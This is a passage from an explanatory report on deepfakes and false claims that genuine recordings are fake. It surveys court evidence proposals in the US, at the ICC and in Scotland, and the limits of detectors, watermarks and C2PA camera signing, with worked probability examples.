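They too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video as fake. A jury like this could be fooled by a cloned phone call or by a lawyer who falsely called a video a deepfake. The tendency to dismiss genuine video conflicts with most of the video studies described earlier, which found no general bias towards disbelief. The test had only 28 items across four types of material, so a few odd-looking genuine clips could have produced this result. The finding that lawyers and judges had no special skill is probably more reliable, since everyone judged the same kind of material.

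A judge who only watches the recording is unlikely to do better than the jury. But a judge, unlike a jury, can order one side to hand over the original file or appoint an expert. Moving the decision to the judge would help only to the extent that judges use those powers. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose that judges use them routinely, without treating any single tool as decisive. They would also make it easier to start the inquiry than the committee's draft does. The person alleging forgery would need "a specific, articulable basis" for the belief, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

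### Evidence that a machine produced

Draft Rule 707 deals with a different problem, AI output that a party openly presents as such. An example is a facial recognition match offered by an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works. The draft would require such output to meet the same tests as a human expert's opinion, which must rest on enough data and a reliable method.

The draft rule matters to disputes about forgery because a detector's result is also a machine's opinion. A lawyer could otherwise show the jury a printout giving a 97% chance that a recording is fake, with no expert there to question about how often the program is wrong. The draft rule would normally keep that printout from the jury, but it might not keep it from the judge, who is not bound by most evidence rules when deciding what to admit.

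The committee published a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025 and received dozens of replies. Civil liberties groups and the New York City Bar Association thought a rule was already needed, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed it, according to the papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The department called the rule premature and vague, said existing rules already covered the problem, and feared expensive arguments over hospitals' fetal heart monitors and cars' crash recorders. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

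In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to the products of AI and added a requirement for advance notice. Under the new version, a party would ordinarily need an expert after all. The committee did not publish this version for another round of comments, but sent both drafts to a 15 October meeting with technical experts that was to consider whether either rule was necessary. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine.

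Neither rule is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. So federal judges still handle deepfake claims under Rule 901(a) and their general powers to exclude misleading evidence and control what lawyers tell a jury.

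Since August 2025, Louisiana's Act 250 has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it in a civil case. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated and offered it without saying so can be punished for contempt and professionally disciplined. This check happens before any dispute over authenticity starts and requires nothing from the court. But the law is aimed at people who submit forgeries and does not cover a lawyer who falsely calls the other side's recording fake. It would also have done little in a case like *Mendones*, where no lawyer submitted the video.

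### "Synthetic doubt" at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court has no juries. Its judges decide both whether to admit an item and what it proves, and they weigh its value as evidence against any unfairness to the accused. They depend heavily on footage from places where witnesses have died or fled. No panel of its judges has yet ruled on a fully argued claim that a recording was AI-generated, so Dashti's proposal for handling synthetic doubt, outlined earlier, has not been tested there.

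The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, shows how such a challenge might work. The warrant relied partly on social media videos that seemed to show him taking part in executions. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before any trial. At a trial, the prosecution would have had to explain where the videos first appeared, who saved them and how, and what other evidence supported their place and date. Al-Werfalli would have needed a concrete reason to doubt these videos beyond the general possibility of forgery, for example a missing original, two versions that did not match, an unexplained edit, or a source known to have spread forgeries.

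The judges would then choose a response based on how strong the doubt was and how important the video was. They might ask for records of how the video was collected, hear an expert, or look for other evidence of the same event. They could also admit the video but give it little weight. Dashti would have them exclude it only in exceptional cases. If the accused gave no concrete reason to doubt the video, the judges would skip the extra checks, but his lawyers could still argue at the end of the trial that it proved little.

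Dashti defends requiring a concrete reason for calling a recording fake by comparing it to the accused's existing duty to notify the court before raising an alibi. Nobody thinks that duty requires defendants to prove their innocence. Dashti concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an alibi is a defence to the charge and a deepfake claim concerns one piece of evidence. The comparison would fail if judges began to expect an expert's report before considering a deepfake claim. Dashti therefore says that if the prosecution holds the original file, judges should consider ordering its disclosure before they call an objection too vague. Prosecutors who call the defence's evidence fake would also have to give concrete reasons.

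The American and international proposals differ mainly in how much a person must do to be heard:

| Rule or proposal | What the person alleging forgery must do | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | Nothing before the judge admits the item | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not authentic |
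| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | Give a specific reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered it | That it is more likely than not authentic |
| Dashti, for the International Criminal Court | Give a concrete reason to doubt it | Whatever the judges think proportionate |

Dashti's version is the best for a victim who has little money. But it relies on judges to spot an invented reason, and a well-paid liar can usually find a gap in the history of wartime footage. Dashti also accepts that it can't help when somebody staged the event for the camera, because the recording itself is authentic.

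### Scotland's second source

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* quotes a textbook on the general principle in Scottish criminal law that one witness's testimony cannot prove a crucial fact without support from a second, independent source. The rule is far older than deepfakes and applies whether or not anyone alleges a forgery, so the accused gains nothing by merely claiming one and is not disadvantaged by being unable to afford an expert.

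Requiring a second source of evidence protects people against forged recordings less than it first appears. In *Gubinas v HM Advocate* (2017), Scotland's criminal appeal court held that once the prosecution has proved where footage came from, a jury may use it to establish facts even if every witness disagrees. The outcome then depends mostly on how well the prosecution can prove the footage's origin. Applying the requirement strictly would also prevent convictions for crimes that only one camera recorded and no surviving witness can describe.

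## What can show that a recording is genuine?

Editors, fact-checkers and viewers have to decide whether a recording is genuine without a court's powers, and most of the tools they can use look for signs of forgery. These tools can expose a forged clip, but they are little help when someone falsely claims that a genuine clip is fake. They currently miss too many forgeries for the absence of such signs to be good evidence that a clip is genuine. Records that a camera digitally signs at the moment of capture are more direct evidence against a false claim of forgery, but they can also cast suspicion on footage that lacks them.

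### How well detectors work

A detector gives each clip a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed forgeries. Some detectors look for faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Others measure how the picture changes from frame to frame, or use an AI model that can describe a scene to judge whether what the clip shows is plausible.

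A detector's high score on standard test sets is weak evidence that it will work on the clips people argue over. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++, a collection from 2019, fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. People who post videos on TikTok or YouTube add subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters, which hide the traces that detectors look for.

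*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated in politics, including genuine ones that somebody had called deepfakes. Given one fake video and one genuine one, the best academic or government detector rated the fake as more likely to be fake 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but also struggled with video. Voices may be easier to check. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that few detectors can analyse video or audio, but that they are better at catching fake audio.

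Detectors work less well on clips that have been shared. To imitate reposting, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, compressed 10,000 videos the way WhatsApp, TikTok, X and similar services do, between one and 20 times each, and then tested 18 detectors. When set to flag 1% of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. The best at that setting, WaveRep, relies on fine detail, which compression discards. Before compression it ranked a fake as more suspect than a genuine video 93% of the time, but after five rounds it was close to guessing. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, a simulation of sharing on social media cut the proportion of fakes caught by a group of specially trained AI models from 46% to 1.4%.

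A liar gains more when a detector flags genuine footage than when it misses a fake. Developers often set the threshold so that a detector flags 5% of the genuine clips in a test set, but it may flag a much larger share of other genuine footage. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found that published detectors with this setting flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of genuine political footage, such as speeches, briefings and protests. Every type of detector tested in *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) flagged genuine videos in at least one public collection at three or more times the intended rate.

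Ordinary camera faults can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested genuine clips with autofocus that kept readjusting, colour fringes, grain from low light, or the skew that phones give to fast-moving objects. These faults raised the false-alarm rate of D3, a motion-based detector, by 39 percentage points. A bystander's video of an arrest at night may well have several of them. Cakiroglu and colleagues showed that someone can get detectors to flag a genuine clip as fake by making tiny changes to it.

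### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a politician calls a genuine clip a deepfake, and a newspaper runs it through a detector that finds nothing. How far this should reassure readers depends on H, the share of forgeries the detector catches, and F, the share of genuine clips it flags. A clean result changes the odds that the clip is genuine as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

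If 20% of clips of this kind are forged, the odds start at 4 to 1. WaveRep, set to flag 1% of genuine clips, catches 14% of fakes. The odds become 4 × 0.99 / 0.86, or 4.6 to 1, so the probability that the clip is genuine rises from 80% to 82%. The table compares this with D3 at its normal setting and with the imaginary detector from an earlier example, which is right 90% of the time:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that a cleared clip is genuine |
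|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, strict setting | 14% | 1% | 78% | 82% |
| D3, normal setting | 74% | 44% | 30% | 90% |
| Imaginary | 90% | 10% | 69% | 97% |

If someone denies that a recording is genuine, a "genuine" result from WaveRep is very weak evidence against the denial, because WaveRep also labels most forgeries genuine. The same result from D3 is stronger evidence, but D3 labels 44% of genuine clips fake, which would wrongly support the denial. Only the hypothetical detector would provide good evidence against denials, and none of the 18 detectors that Liu and colleagues tested came close to it.

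The chance that a flagged clip is fake also depends on how common forgeries are. If only 1% of clips are forged, a clip that WaveRep flags at its strict setting has a 12% chance of being fake, because it flags more genuine clips than forged ones.

Goldstein and Lohn also point out that a clip isn't necessarily authentic just because no detector flags it. They add that detectors improve while a finished video stays the same, so the truth may become clearer with time. This would help a historian or a court more than a voter.

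### How a detector can help a liar

Anyone can use a commercial detector, and some wrongly flag genuine images as AI-generated. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They used 15 authentic photographs related to the war in Iran, from sources such as Reuters and the New York Times. ScamAI called six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, for an overall error rate of 13%. For at least six of the 15 photographs, someone who wanted to discredit the image could have tried all five tools and published only a false result.

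Hive and Sightengine did worst when Blachez and colleagues used AI to change what the photographs meant, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. Sightengine detected only five of these 15 alterations. A tool may rarely flag genuine pictures as fake partly because it flags fewer pictures overall.

The AI detector Hive gave a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a Jerusalem café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and users on X posted the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background caused the false alarm. The percentage made the rumour look scientific, but it measured only how closely the clip resembled the fakes Hive was trained on.

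A detector may also give no usable answer, in which case it cannot refute a false claim that a genuine recording is fake. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the difficult cases its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data.

Some detection tools could not analyse a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister seemed to order an assassination, because they did not support Khmer, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025). Others failed on a Sudanese walkie-talkie transmission because their developers had not trained them on that kind of sound. anlen and Wojciak also describe a supposed video of the Philippine president taking cocaine that was too blurred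 to analyse, and a clip of the Georgian president's voice in which loud music hid the evidence. By contrast, tools easily handled a deepfake of a former Ukrainian presidential adviser who spoke straight to the camera in a quiet room.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to everything it makes. Detection software can look for that signal instead of judging whether the picture looks fake. Google's SynthID, the best-known example, covers images, audio and video. Google first offered a public version of its detector to journalists and early testers in 2025, then built it into Gemini, Chrome and Search, according to the European broadcasters' association EBU.

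In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used a watermark to show that a video posted on X, of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier, was AI-generated. The fact-checker uploaded a still to Verify, an OpenAI tool, which found a SynthID watermark showing that the video was made with OpenAI's software. Hive had estimated a 92.7% probability that the video was AI-generated. The watermark was better evidence than Hive's estimate, because a real camera would not add one.

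OpenAI has adopted Google's watermark, but Verify finds it only in material from OpenAI's tools, and Gemini recognises only material from Google's. A fact-checker who finds nothing with one checker therefore has to try the others. Even if none of them finds a mark, the clip may come from a generator that doesn't add one, or from ordinary editing software. Heavy compression and filters can also make the mark unreadable. EBU journalists found that the detector missed it in a photo of a screen showing an image from Google's tools.

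The absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a clip is genuine, though it would be weak evidence if most forgeries carried one. If 20% of clips were forged and 60% of the forgeries had a readable mark, an unmarked clip would have a 91% chance of being genuine (0.80 / 0.88). But a forger who expects a dispute can choose a generator that leaves no mark, so a smaller share of serious forgeries would have one.

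A watermark can even help someone falsely deny that a recording is genuine. Google's AI tools watermark material they alter as well as material they generate. If a witness used one of these tools to brighten a dark photograph, the person incriminated by the photograph could point to the watermark and claim that the whole picture was AI-generated.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), systems launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply from their first day, while an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market another four months, until 2 December 2026. That extension has now ended. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up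 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

Ball objects that the law requires a mark meant for machines to read, not people. Someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless they have the right detector and think to use it. The duty also applies to the makers of generators, so it doesn't directly help a witness whose genuine video someone has called fake. It might help indirectly by making unmarked forgeries rarer, but only if forgers use products whose makers obey European law.

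### How a camera can sign a picture

Provenance records, also called Content Credentials, provide evidence of where a genuine recording came from, while watermarks and detectors help identify fakes. The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Microsoft, camera makers and news organisations.

When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would change if someone altered the picture. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

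The newspaper then crops the picture. If its editing program supports the standard, it adds a signed entry describing the crop, so a reader can see what changed and which program changed it. If the program doesn't support the standard, the old record may disappear or no longer match the picture. After publication, the reader's software checks the signatures and compares the hash with the picture. A mismatch means someone has changed the file since the last signature, but it doesn't show whether they forged the scene or only brightened it.

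If a camera has signed a photograph, anyone who accuses the photographer of using AI must explain the signature. This is a much better answer to a false denial than a clean result from a detector. However, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a valid record does not prove that the content is true, and readers should trust it only as far as they trust whoever signed it. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a newspaper can put a false caption under a signed photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the C2PA standard leaves some parts of the file unprotected, in an "exclusion range" that the hash doesn't cover. It also criticises promotional material that presents C2PA as a test of authenticity, which its designers never intended.

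A camera's signed record can also mislead. A forger could photograph a screen that shows a fake. Some cameras try to prevent this, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image. Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an AI-generated picture could also carry a valid signature from a phone's camera.

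### Who can sign in 2026

The first consumer camera with C2PA, a Leica, appeared in 2023. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Sony, Nikon and Canon had added C2PA to professional models by 2026. Its inventory also lists Photoshop, Premiere and Lightroom among the programs that keep the record through an edit, and DaVinci Resolve, Final Cut Pro and Avid as having partial support. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers only still images, so a crew filming the mayor's speech could not use it.

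Most disputed footage comes from phones. Google's Pixel camera has the highest security rating that the C2PA programme currently defines, which makes Buchanan's forgery more worrying. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), it signs the data as they leave the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the photograph and sign it with Apple's own signature, outside the C2PA system. Developers objected that people could still photograph a fake image on a screen, and that the user's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

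Human rights workers had wanted something like this for a long time. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that about fifteen years ago people were already dismissing genuine footage from Syria as fake. In response, WITNESS, which Gregory now leads, and the Guardian Project built an app for capturing trustworthy footage, now called ProofMode. They argued that every camera should have an "eyewitness mode", and talked to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017. Generative AI has since made the idea more urgent.

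Platforms are often the least reliable step in showing that a recording is genuine. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a C2PA record, as Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Most viewers can therefore see a newsroom's photograph without the complete history it was published with. YouTube does label some videos as "captured with a camera", but Buchanan got that label onto a video that no camera had captured.

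Leaked audio, which politicians often dispute, benefits least from signing. Sony's and Apple's systems sign photographs, so neither would help a dinner guest who made an audio recording of a mayor.

### What signing does to unsigned footage

As provenance records work better, clips without them may look more suspicious. Anyone can remove a C2PA record, so a forger can publish an unsigned file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter this, checkers would have to treat a missing record as a reason for suspicion.

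Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of clips are forged, 90% of genuine clips are signed and no forgeries are. Of 1,000 clips, 720 are genuine and signed, 80 are genuine and unsigned, and 200 are forged. An unsigned clip therefore has about a 29% chance of being genuine (80 out of 280), compared with 80% if no clips were signed. Signing by other people's cameras makes a witness's unsigned clip less believable, even though the witness has done nothing differently.

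The last column adds a denial, under the assumption used earlier that every victim of a forgery denies it and so do half of the people caught on genuine clips:

| Genuine clips that are signed | Chance that an unsigned clip is genuine | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% | 2% |

Signing makes footage hard for a liar to deny, but it also makes unsigned footage easier to deny. Professional crews would mostly sign their footage of politicians, while footage of a police officer filmed on an old phone would be unsigned.

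Some witnesses will leave a clip unsigned on purpose, because the record attached to a signed clip can state who made it, when and where. These details would make the footage more credible, but they could endanger someone like the Iranians who faced phone searches at checkpoints. A signing system could leave out the person's name, but the witness would still have to trust the company that runs it.

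The calculation treats all unsigned clips alike, but a careful viewer doesn't have to. If almost nobody in a town owns a phone that signs, a missing signature isn't evidence about whether a clip from that town is genuine, and the probability goes back to 80%. Editors and judges can make this adjustment if they know who was filming and with what, but someone who sees the clip on social media with an "unverified" label probably won't.

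### Other evidence of the same event

Checking a clip against independent evidence doesn't require a special camera. The speech that the Ghanaian candidate disowned was filmed from several angles, with a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, a combination that anlen thought almost impossible to fake at the time. Generators have improved since, so footage from several angles is now strong evidence only if it comes from people who don't know each other.

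Investigators usually look for earlier copies of a clip, other footage of the event, witnesses, and landmarks or weather that fix the place and time. Such checks corrected Hive's mistake about Netanyahu's café video, and they can settle cases that detectors leave open. When pro-Russian accounts shared a picture of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, detectors disagreed about whether AI had altered it. According to anlen, analysts resolved the question by tracing related accounts and comparing images in a similar style.

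This kind of evidence works equally well against false denials and forgeries, because it bears on whether the event happened. It can also make up for a missing signature, but more of it is needed. In the earlier example, without signing, a denied clip had odds of 2 to 1 of being genuine, and one good witness raised them to 20 to 1, or 95%. If 90% of genuine clips are signed, the odds for a denied clip without a signature start at 0.2 to 1, and reaching 95% takes two independent witnesses, each as good as the first.

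A phone call between two people has no other witnesses. Phone records might show that it took place, but not what anyone said.

### Specialists

Most newsrooms can't do all this checking themselves, but since March 2023 they have been able to send disputed clips to WITNESS's Rapid Response Force. Its experts have tools unavailable to the public and know when not to trust them. In one Mexican case, public detectors gave conflicting results on a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, while more advanced tools gave a high-confidence result.

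Some specialists have declined cases where the material was too poor, and analysts reported low confidence in the Sudanese walkie-talkie recording. This is more honest than a percentage from a public website, though less useful to journalists on deadline. The larger problem is that a small network of specialists can examine only a few of the disputed clips.

People outside the network also have to believe its findings. Gazis and colleagues recommend combining forensic analysis, signed records and accountable institutions, because each can fail.

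### Making a false denial cost more

Goldstein and Lohn, writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, look at the problem from the liar's side. A candidate weighs what a denial might save against what it might cost. In simplified form, lying pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the denial holds up, G is the support it saves if it does, and C is the extra support the candidate loses if someone exposes the lie. Goldstein and Lohn expect the liar's dividend to shrink if better evidence and a better-informed public lower p, and if firmer norms raise C.

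For example, suppose G and C are both four percentage points in the polls. If the denial has a 60% chance of holding up, the expected gain is 2.4 points and the expected loss is 1.6, so the candidate does better to lie. If signed footage and witnesses cut that chance to 30%, the expected gain falls to 1.2 points and the expected loss rises to 2.8, so the candidate does better to admit that the recording is genuine.

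They trusted provenance more than detectors, since a camera's signature bears directly on whether the footage is real. In January 2024 they argued that provenance needed little new technology, and that the main difficulty was getting everyone from camera makers to social media companies to adopt it. The events of 2026 largely support this. News organisations covering major events have the means and a reason to sign their footage, but those events also have the most witnesses.

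To lower p further, Goldstein and Lohn want newsrooms to warn audiences about false deepfake claims before an election and to decide in advance how they will report a disputed clip. Newsrooms should also check their own material carefully, because publishing one forgery makes later false denials of their reporting more believable. For the same purpose, Goldstein and Lohn recommend teaching people how to check a clip, not merely to distrust it.

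To raise C, parties could promise to withdraw support from candidates who knowingly call genuine recordings fake. Donors and other prominent people could commit to criticising such candidates publicly. Goldstein and Lohn doubt that any one of these steps would change a candidate's mind, but they hope that the steps together might.

There is little evidence for this part of the plan, as they acknowledge. Partisan voters often find reasons to excuse their own side's lies, and few Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. In the example, if a candidate loses only one point from exposure instead of four, a denial with a 30% chance of success is worthwhile again, with an expected gain of 1.2 points against an expected loss of 0.7. If the recording would end a career, G, the gain from a successful denial, is so large that even a lie that is unlikely to work is worth trying. A candidate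 can also lower C, the loss from exposure, by leaving the denial to a supporter.
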